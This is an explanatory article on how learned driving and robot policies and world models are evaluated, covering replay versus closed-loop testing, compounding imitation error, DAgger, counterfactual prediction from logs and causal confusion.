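# Predicting Recorded Behaviour and Acting on Predictions: How Learned Simulators and Their Policies Are Tested

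## What separates a predictor from a policy?

Engineers who build self-driving cars and robots usually start from recordings of people doing the task. They train a model on some of the recordings, then score its predictions by how closely they match what happened next in the others. But a car or a robot has to act, and its actions change what its cameras record next. Researchers therefore have to measure how reliably a good prediction score indicates good driving or good handling of objects.

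A simple traffic example introduces the vocabulary. A car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h). Thirty metres ahead, in the same lane, a slower car is travelling at 12 metres per second. The human driver of the first car brakes gently, slowing by 2 metres per second each second, and after four seconds is moving at the slower car's speed, 14 metres behind it. Cameras and other sensors on the first car record the whole episode.

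The stored episode, called a log, records what the sensors observed and what the driver did. The car carrying the sensors is the ego vehicle, and its speed, acceleration and turning rate are its ego status.

A predictor is a model that researchers score by how closely its output matches what happened next in the recorded log. It might predict another car's position over the next four seconds, the next camera image, or the path the human driver took. A policy is a rule that turns observations into actions that a machine carries out. One neural network can be both. For example, a network that outputs a path serves as a predictor when a researcher measures the distance between that path and the recorded one, and as a policy when a controller converts the path into steering and braking.

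A policy need not predict anything. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, use as a baseline the Intelligent Driver Model, a car-following formula more than twenty years old. It computes an acceleration from the car's speed v and the gap s to the car in front:

dv/dt = a · [1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s*/s)²]

Engineers choose the acceleration limit a, the target speed v₀, the safety margin s* and the exponent δ by hand. Suppose a is 1 m/s², the target speed is 20 m/s and, for simplicity, the margin is fixed at 30 metres. If the ego vehicle is already at its target speed, the first two terms cancel, and the formula gives an acceleration of −1 m/s² at a gap of 30 metres and −4 m/s² at 15 metres. The formula is a complete policy for speed that uses no learning or forecasting.

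A planner is a policy that looks ahead by comparing the predicted results of several candidate actions and picking one. The planner that Dauner and colleagues built on the car-following formula first forecasts the other road users' movements by assuming that they keep their present speed and direction. It then combines five target speeds (20% to 100% of the speed limit) with three lane positions (the centre line and one metre to either side) to make fifteen candidates. It simulates the ego vehicle along each candidate for four seconds, scores the results for rule-keeping, progress and comfort, and sends the best one to the controller. If even that one would end in a collision within two seconds, the planner brakes hard instead. Behind the slower car, with a limit of 20 m/s, the target speeds range from 4 m/s, which is very safe but makes little progress, to 20 m/s, which leaves all the braking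 to the car-following rule.

The forecast in that planner is a one-line assumption. A learned simulator, or world model, replaces it with a trained model that predicts the next observation or state from the history and an action. *World Model for Robot Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) writes this as p(xₜ₊₁:ₜ₊H | xₜ, aₜ:ₜ₊H₋₁, l), the probability of the next H states given the present state x, the actions a over that stretch, and an instruction l such as a goal. Its formula for a policy is p(aₜ₊₁:ₜ₊ₖ | oₜ, l), the probability of the next k actions given the current observation o and the instruction. Actions are therefore an input to the simulator and the output of the policy. A model that doesn't take actions as input can only continue the scene, whereas with a learned simulator an engineer can enter hard braking, see what the slower car does, and then do the same with a lane change.

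### Replaying the record and closing the loop

A replay test, which most of the literature calls open-loop evaluation, goes like this.

1. Feed the model a stretch of the recorded past, say the last two seconds of camera images and ego status.
2. Take the model's output, for instance a path for the next four seconds.
3. Compare that path with the recorded one and store the error.
4. Throw the path away, return to the log, and feed the model the next recorded moment.

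Step 4 matters most. If the model's path has the car braking half a second too late, the next image still comes from the human's drive and shows the gap that the human kept, so the model's error doesn't affect the position it starts from next.

A closed-loop test has no record to return to.

1. Feed the policy the current observation.
2. Execute its action for a fraction of a second, on a real vehicle or in a simulator.
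3. Let the scene move on: the ego vehicle changes position, and so do the other cars (in some simulators they respond to it, in others they only repeat their recorded movements).
4. Take a new observation from wherever the ego vehicle now is, and go back to step 1 until the trial ends.

When a policy brakes late, the gap is shorter and the closing speed is higher at its next decision. The policy must then respond to a situation it created, so small errors can grow into large ones.

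The output alone does not show which procedure produced it. *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Montali, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) describes a public competition for simulated traffic in which every entry submits eight seconds of motion at ten steps per second. A valid entry computes the eighty steps one at a time, adding each to the history and reading the updated scene before computing the next. An entry that computes all eighty steps at once from the initial history breaks the rules, even though its file has the same format.

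A test can use a simulator and still be open-loop. The survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) classes the first version of NAVSIM, a benchmark that uses real sensor logs, as open-loop because the policy receives no feedback. The policy plans once from recorded observations, and software then plays the plan forward for a few seconds and computes a score from collisions, progress and comfort. It seems right to call a test closed-loop if the output changes what the model receives next.

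### Four things that can be under test

A headline reporting a good score for a "driving model" may refer to any of four objects, and a test that supports a claim about one may provide very little evidence about another. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that a driving world model that generates realistic video is not automatically a good planner, and that one that improves planning scores may be a poor simulator.

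The simplest model imitates the recorded driver. Developers train it by behaviour cloning. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues, 2026) defines this as minimising (1/N) Σ ℓ(π(sᵢ), aᵢ), the average mismatch ℓ between the action the policy π chooses in each of N recorded situations sᵢ and the action aᵢ the human took there. A replay test supports the claim that the model's output resembles the human's choice in situations like the recorded ones, but not the claim that the model can drive. Resemblance is also not quite the same as quality, because another competent driver might have overtaken where the recorded driver did not. Guan and colleagues describe a logged path as one driver's realization under one history of interaction.

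A model can instead predict the world's response, such as where the slower car will be or what the camera will show. A replay test also supports a claim about the accuracy of these predictions, but only if the ego vehicle does what the human did. If the human braked gently, the log records the response to that braking but not the response to a lane change. Rahmani and colleagues consider this a problem for nearly the whole field, because developers train models on passive recordings and then use them to work out what would have happened if the ego vehicle had behaved differently.

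A claim about a planner, or any other policy, is about results, such as whether the car settled in behind the slower one without hitting it, braking violently or dawdling. Testing that claim requires a closed-loop test. *WorkIng* (2026), a benchmark of highway work zones, points out that under replay the log fixes how far along the route the car gets, so the score cannot show a trade of progress for safety. But a closed-loop result reflects the forecast, scoring rule and controller together, so a crash alone does not show which part was at fault. The result also holds only for the world in which the test ran, and Guan and colleagues list transfer from simulation to real roads among the things that a simulated test cannot establish alone.

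Finally, a learned simulator can be used to test other policies. Montali and colleagues require entries to their competition to split the simulated world into two factors, π(oᴬⱽ | past) · q(oᵉⁿᵛ | past), where π moves the automated vehicle and q moves everything else. Because the factors are separate, a tester can swap the driving policy without changing the traffic model. Testers then need to show that a policy's result inside the simulator matches its result outside, and the direct evidence for this comes from running a set of policies in both places. The claim that the traffic is realistic is weaker. The competition measures realism by how probable the logged futures are under the simulated ones, which is useful but does not show that the simulator would rank two planners correctly. A tester also needs the simulator to report facts such as whether two cars collided. *From Generation to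 Simulation* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) includes state feedback among the eight capabilities expected of a simulator. Without it, someone has to judge from a generated video of a near miss whether the bumpers touched.

### Error, success and correlation

Displacement error is the distance between a predicted path and the recorded one. Rahmani and colleagues give the two standard versions. Average displacement error (ADE) is (1/T) Σ ‖ŷₜ − yₜ‖, the mean distance between predicted position ŷ and recorded position y over T moments. Final displacement error (FDE) is the distance at the last moment. Papers often write L2 for this straight-line distance.

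In the running case the human's car is 19, 36, 51 and 64 metres down the road after one, two, three and four seconds. Suppose one model predicts 19, 37, 54 and 68 metres. The errors are 0, 1, 3 and 4 metres, so the ADE is 2 metres and the FDE is 4. A second model that predicts 19, 35, 48 and 60 metres has errors of the same size. But the first model's path brakes late and ends 10 metres behind the slower car, still closing, while the second's brakes early and ends 18 metres behind it. A third model keeps to 20 m/s and moves into an empty lane 3.5 metres to the side. Its FDE is 16.4 metres, by far the worst of the three, even though it may be overtaking perfectly well.

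*A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues, 2020) raises the same objection in general terms: several actions can be equally correct, so closeness to one expert's style may be an unfair measure of driving ability. Some benchmarks reduce the penalty by accepting several predicted paths and scoring only the one closest to the recorded path (minADE, minFDE). This is reasonable for a predictor, but a policy has to commit to one path without knowing which will be closest to the recorded one.

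Success rate is the number of successful trials divided by the number of trials. If a policy gets past the stretch with the slower car without a collision in 17 trials out of 20, its success rate is 85%. The rate depends on what the tester counts as success. For example, a cautious policy can fail if there is a time limit. Other benchmarks combine several measures into one score. nuPlan, a planning benchmark with its own simulator and about 1,300 hours of recorded driving, averages time-to-collision, progress, speed-limit compliance and comfort, then multiplies the average by penalties. Dauner and colleagues explain that hitting another vehicle usually reduces the scenario's score to zero.

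To find out whether replay scores are informative about driving, researchers put several policies through both kinds of test and compute a correlation between the two columns of results. Pearson correlation, r, measures how nearly the points lie on a straight line:

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²]

Pearson correlation runs from −1 to 1. Spearman rank correlation, ρ, applies the same formula after replacing every score with its rank, so it depends only on how each test orders the policies. The following example uses four invented policies with two invented sets of driving results.

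| Policy | Replay score | Success rate, example 1 | Success rate, example 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 10% | 10% |
| B | 70 | 12% | 12% |
| C | 80 | 15% | 90% |
| D | 90 | 90% | 15% |

In example 1, the policies rank in the same order in both tests, so ρ is 1, but the points are far from a straight line and r is 0.81. In example 2, policies C and D have swapped results, and r drops to 0.31 while ρ is still high at 0.8. But a team that picked the policy with the best replay score would get one that succeeds 15% of the time and pass over one that succeeds 90% of the time. Four policies are also far too few to trust either coefficient. Since displacement error is better when low and success is better when high, the correlation is negative when the two agree, unless the researchers flip one of the scales.

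### Why researchers replay recordings at all

Researchers use replay tests mostly because the alternatives are expensive or dangerous. A replay test needs only stored files and a computer. Tampuu and colleagues note that testing every incremental improvement on the road is costly, and that trying experimental models in real traffic is "outright dangerous". Under replay, a model that would have rammed a slower car just gets a large error score.

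Replay is also repeatable. Two models receive the same images in the same order, so differences in traffic cannot explain why one scores better. Traffic on a real road never repeats exactly. Simulators can repeat a scene more closely, though Guan and colleagues list randomness and heavy computation among simulators' drawbacks.

When a policy leaves the recorded path, there are no camera images of what it would see next, so a simulator has to generate them with a game engine or a model that reconstructs the scene. If the policy then fails, the artificial images may be the cause. Logs avoid this problem because they contain real camera images, including glare and dirt. Many recordings can't be used for closed-loop tests anyway. The real highway sequences in *WorkIng* are stored sensor data that cannot respond to a policy's actions, and its closed-loop tests run only on the benchmark's synthetic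 scenes in CARLA, a driving simulator.

So teams tend to use replay early, when they have many versions of a model and need to discard most of them. Tampuu and colleagues consider it useful for tuning settings and choosing which error measure to train on. They cite one group that averaged steering error so that rare sharp turns counted as much as straight driving, and used the result to choose which models to test in closed loop.

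## Why do small prediction errors grow once the model is in control?

A steering error that is too small to matter at any single moment can still put a car in the wrong lane, because the car starts each moment from wherever its earlier errors left it. Suppose a learned policy drives at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) along a straight road, and its turning rate is always wrong by 0.5 degrees per second to the left. The heading error grows in proportion to time, so the sideways displacement grows with the square of time:

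displacement ≈ ½ · speed · turning-rate error · time²

With a turning-rate error of 0.0087 radians per second, the car is 0.65 millimetres off its line after 0.1 seconds. After four seconds it is about 1 metre off, enough to put an ordinary car's wheels over the edge of a 3.5-metre lane. After eight seconds it is about 4 metres off and in the next lane.

A replay test that returns the car to its recorded position every 0.1 seconds would record eighty errors of 0.65 millimetres over those eight seconds. These add up to only 5 centimetres, because each reset also straightens the car. A replay test on four-second paths measures the drift better, because the final displacement error includes the full metre. But it doesn't test how the model would steer from a metre off centre, because replay never puts the model there.

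Errors of the same average size can also make the car drift by different distances. In the following table, the turning rate is always wrong by 0.5 degrees per second, and only the direction of the error differs.

| Direction of the error | After 0.1 s | After 4 s | After 8 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 0.65 mm | 1.05 m | 4.2 m |
| Random, redrawn every 0.1 s (typical displacement) | 0.65 mm | 19 cm | 54 cm |
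| Alternates left and right every 0.1 s | 0.65 mm | 2.6 cm | 5.2 cm |

A replay test that averages the size of the turning-rate error gives all three policies the same score.

This arithmetic assumes that the error stays the same wherever the car is. A policy with a camera could steer back towards the centre. If it added one degree per second of correction for every metre off centre, with enough damping to prevent weaving, the car would settle half a metre left of centre, where the correction cancels the error.

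Whether a learned policy steers back like this depends on its training data. As Tampuu and colleagues point out, if the human always drove near the centre of the road, the model has no examples of how to return from the side. Distribution shift is the difference between the situations in the log and those the policy creates. It can lead to compounding error, in which a small error takes the car somewhere slightly unfamiliar, the policy makes a larger error there, and that takes the car somewhere even less familiar.

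### How fast the extra cost can grow

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, derived a limit on the damage that grows with the square of the task's length. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate it as

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

Here J(π) is the expected total cost of running the policy π for T steps, and J(π*) is the same for the expert it imitates. The error rate ε is the probability that the policy picks a different action from the expert, averaged over the situations the expert encounters. The cost of each step must lie between 0 and 1. The theorem assumes nothing about how the policy behaves after its first error, so the bound must cover the worst case, in which every later step has the maximum cost of 1. Roughly, there are T opportunities to make a first error,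 each with probability ε, and up to T such steps can follow.

Suppose two policies each have a 1% chance of error per step over 100 steps. The first recovers from every error immediately, so its expected number of bad steps is 1. The second never recovers, so step t is bad if at least one error has occurred by then, which has probability 1 − 0.99ᵗ. Summing this over the 100 steps gives an expected total of about 37 bad steps. Both policies match the expert 99% of the time on the expert's own states, so they score the same on a replay test.

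Over 50 steps, the policy that recovers averages 0.5 bad steps and the one that doesn't averages about 11. Doubling the length to 100 steps therefore doubles the number of bad steps for the first policy and multiplies it by 3.4 for the second. For the second policy, the growth is close to quadratic while errors are rare and slows later, because a trial of T steps cannot contain more than T bad ones. The bound T²ε is loose here, since at 100 steps it equals 100, which would mean that every step is bad.

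Still, without further assumptions, the bound can be improved only by a constant factor. Ross and colleagues cite an example in which a model predicts each item of a sequence from the one before. In training, it always receives the correct previous item. If it errs 1% of the time with correct inputs, their formula gives about 29 mistakes in a sequence of 100 once the model has to use its own previous output. That is fewer than 37 because in this example a second error can cancel the first.

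### Training on the policy's own mistakes

Ross and colleagues propose a training procedure called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation.

1. The expert does the task, and the engineers train a first policy on the recording.
2. The engineers run that policy and record the situations it gets into, including ones that the expert would never have reached. In early rounds they can leave some of the decisions to the expert, so that the data don't consist mostly of a beginner's failures.
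3. For each of those situations, the expert gives the action that would have been right.
4. The engineers add these examples to all the earlier data and train a new policy on the whole collection.
5. They repeat steps 2 to 4, then keep the policy that does best on validation.

This makes ε the average error rate over the situations that the policy itself brings about, so it already includes any extra errors that follow a first error. A policy with an ε of 1% on these situations makes one error per 100 steps on average.

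The remaining extra cost depends on how well the expert could recover from each error. Ross and colleagues define u as the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards, and the bound becomes J(π*) + uTε. If the expert could always bring the car back to the centre of the lane within five steps, u would be about 5, and so would the extra cost over 100 steps. The extra cost in the bound then grows in proportion to T rather than T². If errors are irreversible, as when a wrong action sends the car over a cliff, u can be as large as T, and the T² growth returns.

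The guarantee for DAgger also requires the number of training rounds to grow roughly in proportion to uT. Some policy of the chosen type has to fit the combined data well, or ε will be large however long training continues. Finally, the proof relies on a strongly convex loss function (one with a single, well-defined minimum), which neural networks generally don't have.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on two video games. In one, a racing game, a linear controller used 25-by-19-pixel images to steer a kart around a track floating in space. Training on more laps by the human expert did not reduce the number of falls, because the laps were much alike and included few examples of recovering from mistakes. With DAgger, which added one lap of data per round, the kart almost never fell off after five rounds and never did after fifteen.

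The other game was Super Mario Bros., where the expert was a planning program with access to the game's internal state. The expert always jumped well before it reached an obstacle, so the imitator had no examples of standing right against one and often got stuck there. More data from the expert didn't help either, but DAgger collected examples from those positions.

The gap between ordinary training and DAgger was much smaller in the DAgger paper's handwriting experiment, at 83.6% accuracy versus 85.5%. The model read words letter by letter, using its guess for the previous letter as a clue to the next. Most of its input was the image of the current letter, which earlier mistakes could not change. When a model drives a car, by contrast, a steering error moves the camera and changes the entire image.

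DAgger is awkward for cars because someone has to let a half-trained policy drive and then label what it should have done. Tampuu and colleagues note that keeping an expert in the loop is expensive and that the number of possible ways to fail is unlimited. They describe cheaper ways to get examples of recovery:

- Engineers can shift and rotate recorded images as if the car had drifted, and pair them with steering commands that would bring it back. Extra cameras that point to the left and right serve the same purpose.
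- They can add noise to the driver's steering while recording. The car wanders, the driver corrects it, and the model trains on the driver's corrections. This works in a simulator but may be too dangerous on a road.
- A program with access to the true map can replace the human expert, so that labels cost almost nothing.

*Mitigating Covariate Shift in Imitation Learning for Autonomous Vehicles* (Popov, Degirmenci and colleagues, 2024) instead uses a learned simulator to generate the unfamiliar situations. ("Covariate shift" is another name for distribution shift.) The simulator predicts a compressed description of the scene that would follow the policy's action. At each step, training continues at random from either this prediction or a description computed from the recorded images. The loss penalises the difference between the two, which encourages the policy to choose actions that lead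 back towards situations the human was in.

In closed-loop tests in CARLA, this policy scored better on several measures than one trained by behaviour cloning. The cloned policy still drove well, which Popov and colleagues attribute mainly to the pretrained network that processes its images. Their method doesn't need an expert on call, but it depends on the simulator correctly predicting the results of actions that no driver took.

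### Button presses and steering angles

Ross and Bagnell's bound counts errors, which suits discrete actions such as pressing buttons on a game controller, where the model either matches the expert or doesn't. Later theoretical results for discrete actions are more favourable. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) summarises earlier work in which a longer task may not worsen the learner's performance at all if the learner minimises the log-loss, which penalises giving the expert's actions a low probability.

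The extra penalty is at most δT, where δ is the probability that a trial contains any error, because trials without errors add no penalty. With a fixed error rate of 1% per step, δ rises to 63% over 100 steps. But longer demonstrations also contain more examples, so if the same rule applies at every step, the error rate per step can fall as fast as the number of steps rises. Then δ stays the same, and the extra penalty remains the same fraction of the worst possible total.

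This argument fails for continuous actions such as steering angles. If the expert steers by 2.00 degrees and the model by 2.01, an all-or-nothing count treats the difference as a full error. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that a learner's distance from a smooth function can shrink like 1/n for n examples while its all-or-nothing error rate stays at 100%. With ε = 1, the bound T²ε becomes T², which is useless. Researchers therefore have to measure how far apart the actions are, and the system can amplify even a small distance.

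Errors can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even in control problems that look harmless. Simchowitz and colleagues construct a family of problems in which the expert's behaviour is smooth and disturbances die out whether or not the expert is in control. For any learning method that uses only demonstrations and produces a smooth, deterministic policy, at least one problem in the family makes the error in execution larger than the error achievable on the expert's data. The factor is proportional to 1.05ᴴ, where H is the number of steps, until the error reaches a ceiling. For 100 steps, 1.05ᴴ is about 130, and for 200 it is about 17,000.

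A simplified version with a single number x shows the mechanism. Here x is the distance from where the expert would be, and at each step it becomes either 1.1x + u or −1.1x + u, where u is the policy's action. The expert always stays at x = 0, so the recordings don't show which rule is true. Near zero, a smooth policy is roughly u = kx for some k. If k is −1.1, the policy removes any error immediately under the plus rule but multiplies it by −2.2 under the minus rule. For any k, the error grows by at least 10% per step under at least one of the rules, so one centimetre of error becomes more than a metre after 50 steps.

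In this simplified version, errors would grow even if the policy did nothing. The full proof uses two possible systems in which doing nothing would be safe, but any smooth policy that closely copies the expert on the recorded states destabilises one of them.

Simchowitz and colleagues also tested common methods on the system they constructed. As they trained a policy by behaviour cloning, its validation loss on expert data fell, but it performed worse when run on the system. A team that chose among saved versions by validation loss would have picked steadily worse ones. Random actions did better than every learned policy, because the system settles by itself unless the inputs keep pushing it away. They designed this system to be difficult, so the size of the effect doesn't predict how large it would be on real robots. But the experiment does prove that a policy's score on held-out recordings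 can improve while its control gets worse, even when the task doesn't look unstable.

They also identify conditions under which imitation with continuous actions works. If disturbances shrink while the learned policy is in control, the error in execution is at most a fixed multiple of the error on the expert's data, however long the trial is. If disturbances shrink by 10% per step and the policy's output changes no faster than its input, that multiple is 30. The steering policy that settled half a metre off centre is an example. But a learner who doesn't know how the system responds can't tell from recordings alone whether disturbances will shrink.

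Demonstrations that cover more states also help. If the expert's states are spread widely enough around the usual path, and the expert corrects disturbances, the factor by which plain behaviour cloning multiplies prediction errors grows only in proportion to H. Some variation in the demonstrations is therefore useful, even though a perfectly consistent expert is easier to predict.

Another option is action chunking, in which the policy chooses several actions at a time and executes them without using new observations in between. In the experiments, chunks of four and eight actions avoided exponential error growth. Simchowitz and colleagues attribute this to the system's stability during each chunk, so the result gives no reason to expect the same in systems where disturbances grow by themselves, such as a pole being balanced. They prove that for such systems, no method that has only recordings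 of the expert can rule out exponential error growth.

These results are consistent with the older bound, but the two use "small error" differently. If it means that the policy almost always takes exactly the expert's action, the extra cost grows at most with the square of the task's length, and sometimes does not grow at all. If it means that the policy's action is always close to the expert's, the outcome depends on whether small deviations shrink or grow under that policy. Demonstrations provide evidence about this only if they contain deviations.

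### Simulators that run on their own output

A learned simulator can drift in the same way even without a policy. *Persistent Robot World Models* (Bardhan, Drozdik and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happens in Ctrl-World, which generates video of a robot arm from its commanded movements. The model receives six recent frames and the commands, and generates the next five frames for each of three cameras. Software adds those frames to the history, drops the oldest ones, and runs the model again.

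During training, the model's history always consists of real frames. In a rollout, the model soon has to continue from frames it generated itself, so a slight blur in one clip becomes part of the input for the next. Bardhan and colleagues show a bowl dissolving into a blob within seconds. They argue that more training of the same kind would not fix this, because the training data never contains flawed histories.

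A simple remedy is to add random noise to the history during training while keeping the clean recorded frames as the target. The simulator then learns to produce good frames from imperfect ones. But random noise doesn't look much like a serious simulator error, such as a half-dissolved bowl, so this probably helps more with small early flaws than with severe drift.

Bardhan and colleagues instead train the model on its own flawed output. Starting from one real observation, the simulator generates up to nine clips in a row. The number is chosen at random so that training includes both light and heavy drift. The simulator then generates sixteen alternative continuations from that point. Software scores each one by how closely it resembles the real camera footage, and training makes the better continuations more likely and the worse ones less likely.

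On DROID, a large collection of robot recordings, the new model scored 14% lower than the strongest earlier model on a standard measure of perceptual difference for the external cameras, and 9.1% higher on a measure of structural similarity for the wrist camera. In a blind comparison, people preferred the new model's videos 80% of the time.

Training a simulator on its own predicted frames resembles DAgger, but the recording already supplies the labels. In DAgger, a policy that steers a car off its line has moved the car, so an expert has to work out what to do next. If a simulator blurs a bowl, the real bowl is unchanged, so the recorded next frame is still the correct target, but only as long as the simulated arm follows the recorded commands.

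## What can a recording not show about actions nobody took?

A driving log records the result of only one action at each moment. If the driver braked, how a lane change would have gone is a counterfactual question, one about an event that did not happen. To answer it, engineers need an assumption about how the world works or data from other occasions when drivers changed lanes. Those data can mislead because drivers who changed lanes usually had a reason to, so their situations may have differed from the one in the log.

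### Observed and imposed actions

Suppose researchers record drivers joining a motorway. On every approach there is a car in the lane they want to enter, and 60% of the time its driver yields by easing off to open a gap. Merging always works if the other driver yields and always fails otherwise, meaning that somebody has to brake hard or the cars touch. The recorded drivers merge only after they see the gap open. The log contains 100 merges, all successful, and 67 approaches on which the merging driver let the other car pass.

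A model trained on this log to predict the result of a merge, with inputs that don't show whether the gap opens, will predict success every time, and it will be right about every merge in any new log of the same drivers. But a policy that merges as soon as it reaches the end of the slip road, whatever the other car is doing, succeeds only 60% of the time.

P(success | merge) = 100%

P(success | do(merge)) = 60% × 100% + 40% × 0% = 60%

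The first line is the success rate on approaches where a driver chose to merge. The second is the success rate if something makes the car merge on every approach, and "do" is the standard notation for such an imposed action. Only a merge that the driver chose is evidence that the other driver yielded.

More data of the same kind makes things worse, if anything, because the researchers become more certain of the wrong number. After 100 successes in 100 merges, a standard 95% confidence interval puts the success rate above about 96%. After 10,000 successes in 10,000 merges, it puts the rate above 99.9%. Merging would presumably still work on the 60% of approaches where drivers did it, but nobody knows whether it would work on the rest, so the log shows only that the new policy's success rate is between 60% and 100%.

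*Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rezende, Danihelka and colleagues, 2020) shows how this error misleads a planner. In its toy problem, an agent that visits a forest meets a teddy bear or a grizzly bear with equal probability, then hugs it or runs away. The reward is 1 for hugging the teddy, −0.5 for hugging the grizzly and 0 for running away, so always hugging averages 0.25. If the agent that collected the data mostly hugged teddies and ran from grizzlies, a model that predicts the reward from the actions alone learns that hugging earns close to 1. A planner using this model will choose the forest over staying at home for a reward of 0.6, even though a policy that looks at the bear first averages only 0.5 in the forest.

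The correct figure can sometimes be computed from a log with a formula called backdoor adjustment:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(z) · P(y | x, z), summed over the values of z

Here x is the action, y is the result, and z is a recorded variable that accounts for the link between the reasons for the action and its result. In the merging case, z is whether the other driver yielded. The formula also needs coverage, which means that the log must have some chance of containing the action for every value of z. Recording the other car's speed would supply z, but nobody merged without a yield, so the log has no data for estimating P(y | x, z) in the 40% of approaches where the other driver didn't yield. A neural network would still output a number for those approaches, probably one extrapolated from successful merges, just as a video simulator can generate successes that would not have happened.

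The problem remains even if the model receives the ego vehicle's plan as an input. *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction* (2021) presents a model that predicts how other drivers' paths shift when the ego vehicle follows a given path. A planner needs this kind of prediction because other drivers react to the ego vehicle. But if developers trained such a model on the merging log and gave it a merge as the plan, it would predict that the other car yields.

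*Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (2026) illustrates a similar failure in nuPlan. The ego vehicle must merge in front of an uncooperative car, and two of the compared planners are overconfident that it will yield, which results in a collision. The paper's proposed planner probes first and uses the other car's response to estimate how cooperative that car is. This single illustrated scene doesn't establish that the training data caused the overconfidence.

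### What would have happened on this occasion?

Knowing exactly how often imposed merges succeed would not settle whether a merge would have worked on a particular day when the driver waited. If two actions each succeed on half of all days, they may succeed on the same days or on opposite days. Even a randomised experiment could not distinguish these cases if it tries only one action per day. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) proves more generally that worlds with different individual counterfactuals can produce exactly the same recorded data, so a perfect model of the data doesn't determine what would have happened under the other action.

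This problem arises when engineers ask whether a different action would have prevented a recorded near miss. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-step method from causal inference that infers the hidden conditions of that occasion from what happened, replaces the action, and then predicts the result under the same conditions. A learned simulator that receives only the earlier history and the new action skips the first step. For example, if a cyclist comes out from behind a van two seconds later in the log, the cyclist was already nearby at the time of the action, but the simulator may generate an empty road.

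Zhang and colleagues built a simulated benchmark in which the true result of the alternative action is known. Direct predictions from two learned simulators did not match that result. Their method transfers the evidence from the log to the new view and uses the simulator to fill in the rest. The method covers only short periods in which the other road users wouldn't have reacted to the change.

*Counterfactual World Models* proposes a simpler correction, which starts from the recorded result and adds the predicted effect of changing the action. Suppose a model predicts that a car will stop in 20 metres under moderate braking and 15 metres under hard braking. In the recording, the car took 23 metres to stop under moderate braking, perhaps because the road was damp. The estimate for hard braking is then 23 + (15 − 20) = 18 metres. This assumes that changing the action makes the same difference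 on every occasion. The assumption fails for merging, because the effect of merging depends on whether the other driver yields.

### A brake light that predicts braking

In the merging example, the model lacked a cue that the drivers had used, but an extra cue can be just as harmful. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of two identical networks that learn to drive by behaviour cloning. One receives images of the road and the dashboard, and the other receives the same images with the dashboard masked out. The dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. Both networks match the recorded actions closely. The network that can't see the dashboard learns to brake for pedestrians, but the one that can see it drives badly because it has learned to brake when the light is on.

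A replay test would miss this. Suppose a one-minute log has ten frames per second, and the driver brakes once, for four seconds. A rule that brakes whenever the light is already on is 99.7% accurate, because it disagrees with the driver in only two of the 600 frames: the first frame of braking, when the light has yet to come on, and the first frame afterwards, when it is still lit. But once the rule controls the car, the car never brakes, because the light has to be on first and only braking turns it on.

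De Haan and colleagues call this causal misidentification, though it is now usually called "causal confusion". They tested for it on five simulated control tasks and video games by adding the previous action to the policy's input. In Pong, the previous action appeared as a symbol on the screen. Policies with this extra information needed many more demonstrations to do as well as policies without it, or never did as well. In Pong, the extra information lowered the error on held-out demonstrations but also lowered the game score.

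They also cite an earlier driving experiment in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. Giving the policy the car's past positions as well as the current image improved its perplexity (a measure of prediction error) on held-out data from 0.989 to 0.834. But the average number of collisions rose from 3.4 to 6.5, and the distance driven fell by almost half. Causal confusion would produce this pattern, although the collision counts varied a lot and the comparison doesn't show what the policy was relying on. The car's own speed and acceleration can provide a similar shortcut.

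Someone could reveal the mistake immediately by switching the light on and off by hand and watching whether the driver brakes. De Haan and colleagues automate a similar test. They train one network that can work with any subset of its input features, run it with different subsets in the real task, and keep the subset that earns the most reward. In two of the control tasks, this found the true causes within tens of trial runs. Asking an expert instead also worked in those two tasks, with far fewer queries than DAgger, but it was ineffective in the Atari games. Both methods need information that isn't in the log, and all of these tasks were much simpler than driving.

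The log alone is sometimes enough if the engineers already know which cue is misleading. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) targets policies that copy the previous action, and its method never runs the policy during training. The researchers are adding their own assumption to the data when they specify the misleading cue, and it would not help against one they hadn't thought of.

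### Putting the rest of the world on rails

Some counterfactuals are easier than others. A simple physical model can predict fairly well where a car would have gone if its driver had steered differently, but it is much harder to predict how other drivers would have reacted. Chen, Koltun and Krähenbühl (2021), in *Learning to drive from a world on rails*, model the ego vehicle's movement and assume that nobody reacts. Formally, the next state of the surroundings depends only on their present state:

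worldₜ₊₁ = T(worldₜ)

Replaying the other cars' recorded movements regardless of what the ego vehicle does makes it possible to evaluate actions that nobody took.

1. Record 2,400 frames of a simulated car under random steering, throttle and braking, and fit a model of how it moves. Random controls are imposed actions, so no driver's reasons distort the data.
2. At each moment of a driving log, place the ego vehicle in every cell of a grid with 96 × 96 positions, four speeds and five headings.
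3. Work backwards from the end of the log. For each of 28 actions in each cell, add the immediate reward to the discounted value of the state that the action leads to.
4. Train a policy that sees only camera images and its own speed to prefer the actions with high values.

The grid has 184,320 cells, so each recorded moment gives a value for each action from many positions, including ones at the edge of the lane that the recorded driver never visited. The method doesn't need to know which actions the driver took.

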